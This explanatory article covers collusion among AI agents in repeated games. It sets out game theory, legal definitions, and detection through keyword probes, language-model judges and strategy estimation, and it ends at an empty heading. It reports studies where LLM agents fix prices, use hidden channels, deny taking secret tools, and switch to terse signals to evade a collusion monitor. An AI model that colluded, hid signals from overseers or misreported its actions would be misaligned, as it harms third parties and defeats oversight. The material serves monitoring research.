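# Detecting Collusion Among AI Agents in Repeated Games: Behavioural Signatures and Keyword Probes

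## What counts as collusion in a repeated game?

Collusion among AI agents is coordinated behaviour by two or more autonomous programs that benefits the programs, or the people they act for, at someone else's expense. Some of these programs are small learning algorithms that only set prices. Others run on large language models, taking in instructions and observations as text and usually writing out some reasoning before they act. Economists have studied pricing the longest, partly because sellers already use software to set prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon's marketplace in 2015, and a count of more than 130 companies selling pricing software in 2021.

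Detecting collusion first requires a definition of it. Economists, computer scientists and courts define it differently, and a game with two players and two moves is enough to show the differences.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. With a common choice of payoffs, they earn the following:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
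|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Game theorists label the four numbers T = 5 (the temptation to defect), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Research on collusion uses this one-round equilibrium as the competitive benchmark, the outcome to expect if each agent makes its best reply within the round.

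### When repetition makes cooperation pay

If players meet repeatedly and see each other's past moves, a player's move in one round can change the other's move in the next. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rounds count. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point two rounds away is worth δ², and so on. The same δ can also represent the probability that there is a next round.

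The simplest strategy that exploits this link is grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection by either player, then defect for ever. Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating collects 3 in every round, for a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 5 once. From the next round on the other player defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and each later round brings 1:

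T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ) = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, defection is worth more, at about 5.4 compared with 4.3 for cooperation. Postponing the defection does not help, since the rest of the game looks the same from every round. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone.

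Under this condition, cooperation can last between players who pursue only their own payoff, but it is not guaranteed, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ. More forgiving strategies can also support cooperation, each under its own condition. The argument also assumes that the game has no known last round. If both players know which round is last, neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation between agents who know the final round therefore needs an explanation other than grim trigger.

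### Two sellers and the people who buy from them

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) imagines two online sellers of the same goods, such as books. Each seller's manager installs a program that experiments with prices to find higher profits. Neither manager understands her own program or knows about the other's. Profits dip slightly for a while, then prices and profits both rise, and both managers are pleased.

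If the booksellers can choose between only two prices, they are playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting. A lone undercutter takes most of the sales and earns 5, while two sellers who both charge the low price earn 1 each. Riemer and colleagues (2026) draw the same parallel in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, but they caution that real sellers can choose among many prices above the competitive one and may struggle to settle on one without talking. The Prisoner's Dilemma offers only one way to cooperate, so agents who manage it have solved an easier problem than agents who keep prices high in a market.

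The payoff table leaves out the buyers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that buyers as a group gain 8 points in a round when both prices are low and 2 when both are high. When the sellers move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, they jointly earn 4 more points per round and the buyers gain 6 fewer.

Now take two programs inside one company that share a network connection. Each can hog the connection or hold back, the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and nobody outside the pair notices either way. If both hold back for a hundred rounds, the action trace, the round-by-round record of both agents' moves, shows a hundred mutual cooperations. The booksellers' trace after a hundred rounds of high prices is identical, so no analysis of the moves can distinguish the two cases. Yet the company wanted its programs to cooperate, while the buyers would much rather the booksellers did not.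 A trace therefore can't prove collusion until someone has stated whose interests count.

### Definitions by outcome, by strategy and by harm

Many computational studies define collusion by its outcome. Bichler and colleagues adopt such a definition from the economists Abada and colleagues, in which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms persistently produce outcomes above the competitive level without any human having designed them to. Abada and colleagues defend the definition on the grounds that high prices hurt consumers whatever rule produced them. The test is easy to apply in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the competitive benchmark is a payoff of exactly 1 per round and anything persistently above it counts. It is harder to apply in real markets because, as Riemer and colleagues concede, nobody knows their demand functions, so nobody can measure how far profits exceed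 the competitive level.

Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies with a reward–punishment scheme, under which a firm that keeps to the high price can expect high prices from its rivals and a firm that undercuts can expect retaliation. This causal link between what a firm does now and what its rivals do later distinguishes collusion from high prices alone, which firms could also get by persuading a government to impose a price floor. His first example is grim trigger applied to prices, in which each firm starts at the high price, stays there as long as every firm has, and otherwise drops to the competitive price. The retaliation may also be a short spell of very low prices followed by a return to the high one. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract without a court to enforce it, so the penalty must be severe enough to deter undercutting, and the firms must find it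 in their own interest to carry it out. For the booksellers, the penalty is severe enough when δ ≥ 1/2.

In practice, an outcome can meet one definition of collusion without meeting the other. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, built a model of two firms that care only about current profit. Such firms have δ = 0, so no threat about the future could hold them to a high price. Their prices still rose repeatedly to the level a cartel would choose. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar result for Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. High prices can emerge with positive probability and then persist forever, and a pair of strategies with no punishment can support them.

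Bichler and colleagues also report work by Douglas and colleagues on bandit algorithms in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These algorithms learn only from the payoff of the option they have just tried. They keep no record of the other player's moves, so they cannot punish defection. Even so, a deterministic algorithm always learned to cooperate, while one that explored at random never did. In Bichler and colleagues' own pricing experiments, bandit algorithms kept prices high only when every seller ran the same version of certain algorithms, and the effect shrank as the number of sellers grew.

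These cases count as collusion by outcome but not by strategy. The difference matters little to a buyer paying the high price. It matters more to an investigator, because knowing that the sellers use a reward–punishment scheme helps her explain why the price stays high and predict what would happen if one seller cut it. But she cannot infer such a scheme from a record of unbroken cooperation. Two grim-trigger players who always cooperate never have to punish each other, so their record looks the same as that of two players who cooperate unconditionally.

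Computer scientists most often start from the harm-based definition of collusion in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), which focuses on the people who lose. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), Foxabbott and colleagues found three ingredients in ordinary usage: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. They dropped secrecy because the harm is there whether or not the agents hide anything, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any.

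What remains is a comparison. Let π be a joint policy, a full set of rules for how every player moves, and let U(π) be a player's expected discounted total under it. Another joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for a group of at least two colluders against a separate group of at least one victim, if

- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if, in addition, π and π′ are both Nash equilibria.

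In the bookseller example with δ = 0.9, the buyers are a third player who has payoffs but no moves. Under π both sellers always undercut, so each earns a total of 10 and the buyers get 80. Under π′ both sellers play grim trigger, so each earns 30 and the buyers get 20. Both policies are equilibria, so π′ is strongly collusive. If the sellers instead keep the price high unconditionally, the totals do not change, but either seller could earn 5 in every round by always undercutting. That policy is therefore not an equilibrium and is only weakly collusive. The programs sharing a network connection do not collude, because there is no victim.

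| Case | By outcome: payoffs above the benchmark | By strategy: reward and punishment | By harm: a victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers playing grim trigger, prices high | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Two sellers who price high whatever happens | Yes | No | Yes, weakly |
| Two programs playing grim trigger over a shared connection | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the definition based on harm distinguishes the booksellers from the network programs, and only because whoever modelled the game included the buyers and chose a baseline π for comparison. If prices were already high in the baseline, the same conduct would count as harming nobody.

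Rose and colleagues object to several parts of this definition. It assumes that every agent has known and coherent utilities, which language models may lack, and its strong form also assumes equilibrium play. It fixes who is a colluder and who is a victim, although agents can change roles during a game. The injured party may also be someone outside the game. They cite a 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which harmed the company but left no agent worse off. Adding the outsider as a player without moves, as with the buyers, answers this last objection in theory, provided the analyst knows beforehand who the outsider is.

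Their own definition relies on an outside party, such as the platform's operator, to label certain actions as harmful, rather than on utilities. A group colludes when its members have communicated and then all take such an action. They would have liked to require that the communication caused the action, but establishing that requires re-running events with a message removed, so they settle for correlation. They consider communication essential because agents without it are merely coordinating, yet they count observing others' past actions as communication. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with visible moves, every pair of players therefore meets the communication condition from the second round on, and whether they collude depends only on whether both take an action labelled harmful.

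### Is collusion only cooperation that someone dislikes?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems work together, describes collusion simply as "undesired cooperation". *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces it to undesirable cooperation. Read literally, this makes collusion a matter of the speaker's point of view. That view is fairly plausible, because developers train agents to divide up work and keep to arrangements with other agents, and the same abilities serve a price cartel. Nearly anyone can also claim to be the victim. If a monitoring program reports a misbehaving agent to its human supervisors, the monitor and the humans get what they wanted at the agent's expense, which has the form of collusion against the agent.

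One reply is to make secrecy part of the definition again. The threat model in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended and benefits the colluders at others' expense. This excludes the monitor, which has no need to hide its report. But it fits the booksellers badly, because their prices are on a public web page and buyers still pay them.

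Calling conduct collusive does involve a value judgement, but only in deciding whose losses count and against which baseline. Once that is decided, whether two agents gained while those people lost is a question of fact, and people who disapprove of different things can still agree on the answer. The mechanism is also a question of fact. Harrington treats collusion as conduct that exists whether or not a law forbids it, and mentions an arrangement between Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples to restrict competition in alum, more than four centuries before the United States passed its first federal competition statute. Describing the mechanism need not mean attributing intent to the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and state that they imply no human-like intent.

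### Tacit and explicit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the agents arrange it through messages, and tacit when only their reactions to each other's moves sustain it. For example, two booksellers' programs collude explicitly if they arrange a price by email, and tacitly if they reach the same price through trial, error and retaliation, though buyers pay the same in both cases.

Competition law treats the two very differently. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, which courts now read as a ban on agreements to limit competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly covers agreements and "concerted practices". Harrington points out that courts describe an agreement as a state of mind, such as "a meeting of minds", which is much like the mutual understanding that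 any collusive scheme needs. But judges also care how the firms reached that understanding. They want evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and successful plaintiffs have almost always shown an overt act of communication. A firm that merely watches and matches a rival's price, as a petrol station might do with one across the road, breaks no law. Harrington concludes that programs which learn to collude without human intervention do not violate Section 1 as it stands.

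Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it so hard to sustain without communicating, and that this reason no longer holds once software can do it reliably. They would require agents to pass a behavioural certification before making market decisions. Their opponents answer that a program that watches prices and responds to them is doing what any human manager is allowed to do, and that the law should not hold machines to a stricter standard. California recently passed a statute protecting plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Harrington has also proposed a test, summarised in Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, that infers an agreement from prices. If competing firms have unlawfully agreed to adopt the same outside supplier's pricing algorithm, the prices it sets should rise as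 more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than other firms.

### Words and moves

An investigator therefore has two kinds of evidence, what the agents write and what they do. The written evidence consists of the messages agents send one another and their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it acts. A keyword probe searches this text for telltale terms. The record of the agents' actions is the action trace, in which an analyst looks for a behavioural signature, a measurable pattern more likely under collusion than under independent play. Harrington explains that courts came to rely on communication because nobody can observe the strategy in a manager's head, and communication is the closest an outsider can get to it. A pricing algorithm's strategy, by contrast, is in its code. Language models fit neither description well, since they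 produce plenty of text but no readable rule. Riemer and colleagues steered the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, towards strongly collusive or strongly competitive pricing, and another language model could not tell from the reasoning which way it had been steered. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

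## How does a keyword probe work, and why is it fragile?

A keyword probe is the easiest detector to build because it needs only text and a list of words. The analyst first chooses which text to search. Messages contain what agents tell each other, while the chain of thought may contain plans that an agent never sends. She then lists words or regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many strings. For example, `\bundercut` matches "undercut", "undercuts" and "undercutting", because `\b` marks the edge of a word and the pattern allows any ending. A program counts the matches in each message or game and labels as collusive any whose count reaches a threshold the analyst has set.

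The right threshold depends on how much text the program scores at once. Suppose an innocent message has a 1% chance of matching the list by accident, independently of the other messages. A rule that flags a game on a single match would then flag 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, of innocent games with 60 messages, and 72% of those with 128. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent games but misses colluders who write little. To choose a threshold, the analyst needs examples of both colluding and innocent games to measure the probe's recall (the share of colluding games it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of innocent games it flags).

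### Coding the messages in a card game

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, applied regular expressions to messages from Liar's Bar, a bluffing game for four players. A player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match the round's target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. Two of the players, small language models named Mike and Luke, had accepted a channel that the other two could not see. They sent 1,869 messages through it over 31 games.

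The researchers checked each message against seven lists of patterns. One match was enough to put a message in a category, and a message could fall into several.

| Category | Examples of matching text | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy directive | "let's target", "I suggest", "strategy" | 93.3% |
| Alliance affirmation | "partner", "alliance", "work together" | 90.2% |
| Hand-sharing | "my hand", "I have 2 kings" | 79.6% |
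| Non-challenge pact | "won't challenge", "no challenge" | 73.7% |
| Target selection | "target" or "eliminate" followed by a player's name | 73.6% |
| Secrecy awareness | "secret", "confidential", "don't tell" | 45.3% |
| Bluff coordination | "I'll bluff", "deceive" | 12.3% |

This coding described collusion that the researchers already knew about. Every message came from a channel between two allies, so they had no threshold to set and no innocent messages on which to measure false alarms. Used as a detector, the lists would probably raise many false alarms, since people working honestly on a shared project also write "I suggest" and "work together". The results would also depend on whether messages or whole games were scored, because the patterns for bluff coordination matched only one message in eight but at least one message in every game.

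Zeng and Rudzicz caution that the percentages measure how often agents used the listed wording, not how often they did the things it refers to. The lists miss paraphrases, and they also match words that the agents may have copied from their instructions, such as "secret" and "partner". It is harder to judge whether the instructions also prompted the pacts. The researchers write that no prompt requested them, but in a separate condition of the experiment, the invitation to share secret strategic hints lists never challenging the other player as a commitment. The invitation to the message channel followed the same template. Mike and Luke did challenge far less often once they had the channel, so the pacts were not empty, but the invitation may partly explain why they wrote them so often.

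### Where word lists do well

Word lists work best when agents fix prices openly. In the auctions in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models told to maximise their own profit, traded for eight rounds. They could message one another, but the prompts did not suggest any use for the messages. Sellers proposed price floors, took turns winning and told each other not to undercut. One seller running on Grok 4, a model from xAI, wrote "Let's rotate who gets the high bid", and one running on DeepSeek-R1 proposed a minimum price of 110 dollars to prevent undercutting.

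In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) saw similar messages in a market with five buyers and five sellers. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at $90. One seller asked the others to "remain disciplined above $96.57".

A list containing "undercut", "rotate" and "disciplined" would find these messages with very little effort. An investigator can then read each matched line and judge whether the program was right. Since courts look for overt communication, one such line may be very useful to her even if the probe misses most of the rest. Reid and colleagues likewise consider open collusion the kind that message monitoring is most likely to catch.

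It is unknown how much of the collusive talk in these auctions a word list would catch. The quoted messages are a selection of collusive ones, and the overall figures in *An inquiry into emergent collusion* come from a language model, OpenAI's o3, which read the logs and scored each game for illegality out of 10. It gave a score of at least 7 to 75% of Grok 4's games, 19% of Grok 3 Beta's and 51% of its own. These percentages are based on one model's scores, so they are not a count of cartels against which a list could be tested. A word list would also miss some messages that openly fix prices. For example, the Grok 4 seller that proposed the rotation also wrote "I'll ask 90. S2/S3 please ask 91+", which sets three sellers' prices in words that any honest trader needs.

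### Collusion that leaves no words

A keyword probe cannot find tacit collusion if the agents write nothing about it, and many pricing algorithms write no text at all. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The algorithms had no explicit communication channel, so there were no messages to search.

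Language models produce text that a keyword probe can search, but an agent can keep its price high because of a note that last round's price worked well, without any mention of collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient language-model agents settled on prices above the competitive level in repeated play, while agents that considered only the present priced competitively.

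### Innocent uses of the listed words

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" is the name of a legal move. An agent that works out why it should defect will probably write something like "if I cooperate and the other defects, I get 0", and a probe that lists "cooperate" will count that as a match. Innocent agents that reason more carefully about their options will name them more often and so trigger more false matches.

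Words that sound more incriminating have the same weakness. Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for accepting secret tools that the offer described as unfair to other players, and 40 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusing them. Using similar lists of patterns for the two models, they found mentions of unfairness in 90% of the acceptances and 87.5% of the refusals. A probe that searched for this vocabulary would flag acceptances and refusals about equally often. The keyword "collusion" would do no better, because several of Claude's refusals use it or "colluding" to name what the model was declining to do.

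### Other words, or none

A keyword list matches only the expressions its author thought of. An English list containing "undercut" misses the German *nicht unterbieten* ("do not undercut"), and agents working together can develop their own jargon. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) studied a small German wiki that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI models used in mid-2026 as an improvised message board, where they passed on answers to research tasks. Murtuza first searched the wiki's revisions for general words about communication, such as "message", "send", "reply" and "notify", which matched 33 of 13,692 revisions. The count stayed at 33 after a correction to the data added 3,175 revisions, including those of the front page, where much of the communication had taken place.

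Murtuza then read samples of the text and found that the agents wrote "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", numbered their rounds and signed their posts. A list rebuilt from this vocabulary matched 4,320 revisions, or 31.6%. Every revision in a sample of 132 matches contained at least one of the stronger terms. This check guards against false alarms but does not measure how many messages the new list still misses. The list also detects communication in general, not just collusion, and he could write it only after seeing how these particular agents wrote.

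Agents may also change their wording because they are being monitored. In one condition, Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that an overseer was checking their messages for collusion. One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Once the overseer gave a message its highest collusion score, the experimenters limited all sellers to five characters per message. Some then sent "~" or "↓", which the researchers read as possible signals to hold or lower the price, and one sent "wait". Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid whatever a message monitor flags, since this would reward them for finding less visible ways to collude.

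A keyword probe finds nothing when agents communicate in numbers instead of words. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, they had to communicate by sending ten numbers each round, with no agreed meaning. About 74% of the numbers they sent were 0 or 1. These messages may not have contained much for a probe to find. Among pairs with at least one agent instructed to be selfish, cooperation in the last round was generally no higher with these numbers than with random ones, but it was higher when the agents could write in English. Agents can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that a monitor that reads only the conversation can in principle always be fooled.

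### Talk without action

Even when a probe correctly finds a plan to collude, the agents may not carry it out. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten trading sessions with messaging between sellers and ten without. In the sessions without messaging, the sellers' private reasoning still showed some inclination to coordinate, but after the first ten of the thirty rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price. A probe that searched their reasoning in round 20 could flag a cartel that had no effect on the market.

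With messages, the sellers kept asking for more than 90 dollars. But the average trade price was 90.52 dollars (95% confidence interval 88.06 to 92.87), so it is unclear whether buyers paid more than the competitive price even then. *Colosseum* uses the term "collusion on paper" for plans that agents make in text and often do not act on.

A keyword probe can also produce false negatives. Zeng and Rudzicz report that some recent models accepted a secret tool and then denied it when only their public report was visible. A probe that searched those reports for an admission would miss the agents that had taken the tool.

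### A new prompt, a new vocabulary

The operator's prompt affects both how agents write and how they play, and the two can change together or separately. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier pricing experiments in which small changes to the prompt altered both the kind of reasoning agents wrote and the prices they set. It adds that such a correlation does not show that the reasoning caused the prices.

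In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Buscemi and colleagues, pairs that the researchers had instructed to be cooperative cooperated fully in the last round whether they exchanged English sentences, strings of digits or nothing. A keyword count would have dropped to zero without the English sentences, even though these pairs ended the game in the same way. Their cooperation harmed nobody, and it probably came from the instruction rather than from any threat of retaliation, because the agents knew which round was last.

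Names have a similar effect. In the Liar's Bar study, every pattern for target selection includes the name of one of the four players. If the researchers had renamed the players but kept the same patterns, that category would have fallen from 73.6% of messages to zero, even if the allies had chosen the same targets.

### The same play under new names

The names of the moves can do even more damage, as an example with invented transcripts and counts shows. The two booksellers' programs play ten rounds, cooperating with a high price and defecting with a low one. The probe counts words beginning with "cooperat" along with "agree", "deal" and "promise", and flags a transcript with five matches or more. The four transcripts are as follows:

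- **A:** The programs promise each other to keep the price high, and they do.
- **B:** They keep the price high without exchanging messages. Their reasoning consists of notes such as "cooperate again".
- **C:** Each program reasons at length that defecting pays more whatever the other does, and both undercut in every round.
- **D:** They promise each other to keep the price high, and both undercut in every round anyway.

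The analyst scores the transcripts as written. She then replaces every form of "cooperate" with the letter J and every form of "defect" with K, and scores them again.

| Transcript | Prices in all ten rounds | Matches, original names | Label | Matches, neutral letters | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both high | 18 | Collusion | 6 | Collusion |
| B | Both high | 8 | Collusion | 0 | No collusion |
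| C | Both low | 9 | Collusion | 0 | No collusion |
| D | Both low | 13 | Collusion | 6 | Collusion |

Each transcript's action trace is the same in both scorings, apart from the letters that stand for the moves, but two of the probe's four labels change. If colluding means keeping the price high at the buyers' expense, only A and B collude. The probe flags all four transcripts when the moves have their original names, and one colluding and one innocent transcript when they have neutral letters. In both scorings, a flag doesn't help the analyst tell a colluding pair from an innocent one.

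Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. With a threshold of 14 matches, the probe would have flagged only A under the original names, which is an improvement, but nothing under the neutral letters. Removing "cooperate" from the list gives the same scores as renaming the move. This correctly clears C, but it also wrongly clears B, which had been flagged only because the name of the move was on the list.

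Editing stored text guarantees that the moves stay the same. If an analyst instead reran the agents with neutral letters, they would have to check that the agents still played the same way, since a language model may respond to the friendly connotations of the word "cooperate".

### A language model as judge

Many researchers now replace the word list with a second language model that judges the text. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al.) showed judges an agent's chain of thought, asked whether the agent was colluding over prices, and recorded the probability that the judge's next word would be "Yes". It also tried asking for a score from 1 to 10. A capable judge can recognise a paraphrase or a price-fixing offer in German, and it can often tell from context whether "cooperate" refers to a move or a pact, so it should handle transcript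 C better than the word list did.

Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the sellers' reasoning from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination. They tested the ratings for consistency, which is easier to measure than accuracy, by drawing 500 rounds at random and obtaining ten ratings of each. Agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But all ten ratings came from the same model with the same prompt and a setting that allowed little randomness. A model that consistently mistook the name of a move for a pact could produce equally high agreement.

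Rose and colleagues tested accuracy on 20 runs of a simulated card game in which agents colluded by passing on a card count, and 20 control runs in which they did not. They varied both the judge and how much information it had.

| Judge | Colluding runs flagged, of 20 | Control runs flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no special information | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
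| Qwen3-32B, shown examples | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no special information | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples | 20 | 0 |

Without special information, the weaker model missed nearly all the collusion, and the stronger one flagged every run, including all the innocent ones. Only Claude Sonnet 5 with examples made no mistakes, but Rose and colleagues note that it was vastly more expensive and also needed a description of the behaviour to look for. Someone therefore had to know beforehand what collusion would look like in this game, much as Murtuza had to read the wiki before writing his word list. Because there were only 20 control runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14% even with a perfect record.

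A better judge does not help when the text lacks the evidence. Riemer and colleagues' judge could not tell collusive from competitive reasoning, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents kept prices above the competitive benchmark even though their stated reasoning closely matched their behaviour. In transcript B, a judge that reads only "J again" can tell that the agent is repeating a move, but not that the move is a high price or that the other seller is doing the same. Transcript D contains a clear promise to keep the price high, but only the moves show that both programs broke it.

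## Can an agent's strategy be identified from its moves?

An investigator who sets aside the agents' words can still examine the record of their moves. But whether two sellers use a reward–punishment scheme depends on what each would do if the other undercut, so the investigator has to infer the rule behind the moves. Several methods for doing this work well when the other player's behaviour varies, but poorly when both players cooperate throughout, which is the case that matters most for collusion.

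### Strategies as four probabilities

A memory-one strategy chooses the next move from the previous round's outcome alone. Writing C for cooperate and D for defect, with the agent's own move first, the previous round can have ended in CC, CD, DC or DD. The strategy therefore consists of four probabilities of cooperating,

p = (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD),

and an opening move. For example, p_CD is the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Five strategies come up again and again:

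| Strategy | Vector | Rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate whatever happened |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the other player's last move |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat your last move if the other cooperated, otherwise switch |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate only if both cooperated last time |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect whatever happened |

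All of these strategies except always-defect cooperate in the first round. In win-stay lose-shift, a "win" is a payoff of 3 or 5, which an agent gets when the other player cooperates, and a "loss" is a payoff of 0 or 1.

The rules differ most after a mistake. Suppose two booksellers' programs use the same rule and one of them undercuts by mistake. If both play tit-for-tat, the other program undercuts in the next round, the first then retaliates, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. If both play win-stay lose-shift, they both undercut once and then return to the high price. If both play grim trigger, the price stays low permanently.

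### Estimating the probabilities from counts

To estimate the vector, an analyst groups the rounds by the previous round's outcome and counts how often the agent cooperated in each group. The invented counts below are for a game of 100 rounds. They cover 99 moves because the first round has no previous outcome.

| Previous outcome | Times it occurred | Agent then cooperated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
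| CC | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| CD | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |
| DC | 14 | 10 | 0.71 |
| DD | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

The estimate (0.95, 0.20, 0.71, 0.20) is closest to tit-for-tat, with some noise.

The same counts give two simpler measures. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's retaliation rate as the share of the opponent's defections that it answers with a defection in the next round, and its forgiveness rate as the share that it answers with cooperation. In the example, the opponent defected 25 times before the last round and the agent responded with a defection 12 + 8 = 20 times, so its retaliation rate is 80% and its forgiveness rate is 20%. The two rates always add up to 100%, so reporting both adds no information.

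In terms of the vector, with n for the number of times each outcome occurred,

retaliation = [n_CD(1 − p_CD) + n_DD(1 − p_DD)] / (n_CD + n_DD).

The retaliation rate is thus an average that depends on the opponent as well as the agent. Against an opponent that always defects, a win-stay lose-shift player alternates between cooperating and defecting, so its retaliation rate is about 50%. This player always defects after CD and never after DD, but an agent that retaliates at random half the time would have the same rate. An analyst who has enough data should therefore look at the probabilities of defecting after CD and after DD separately.

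Often there is not enough data to identify an agent's strategy. If the opponent defected only twice and the agent retaliated both times, the estimated retaliation rate is 100%, but an agent that retaliates only half the time would produce the same result in one out of four such games.

### When several rules fit the same moves

In ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the outcome CC precedes nine moves and the other three outcomes never occur. The analyst can estimate p_CC as 9/9, but the other three estimates are 0/0. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger all have p_CC = 1, so all four fit perfectly. More rounds of mutual cooperation would not distinguish them, because they differ only in their moves after a defection.

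Now suppose the opponent defects once, in round 4, and otherwise cooperates whatever the agent does. In round 5, an agent that always cooperates still cooperates, while agents following the other three rules defect. In round 6, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation because the opponent cooperated in round 5. Win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger both prescribe defection after DC, so agents using either rule keep defecting, with identical moves, for as long as the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects again, for example in round 8, the outcome is DD. In the next round, the win-stay lose-shift agent returns to cooperation, while the grim-trigger agent keeps defecting.

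| Round | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | **D** | C | C | C | **D** | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |

How much an investigator can learn about an agent's strategy from its moves therefore depends on the opponent's moves. This is a problem because a successful cartel produces few defections to learn from. The investigator can wait for an accidental defection or, if she controls one of the agents, make that agent defect.

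Even two well-placed defections identify an agent's rule only if it is known to come from a given list. The tit-for-tat player in the table never experiences mutual defection (DD), so its moves also fit the vector (1, 0, 1, 1), which describes an agent that cooperates after DD. They also fit many rules with longer memories.

### Exact rule matching

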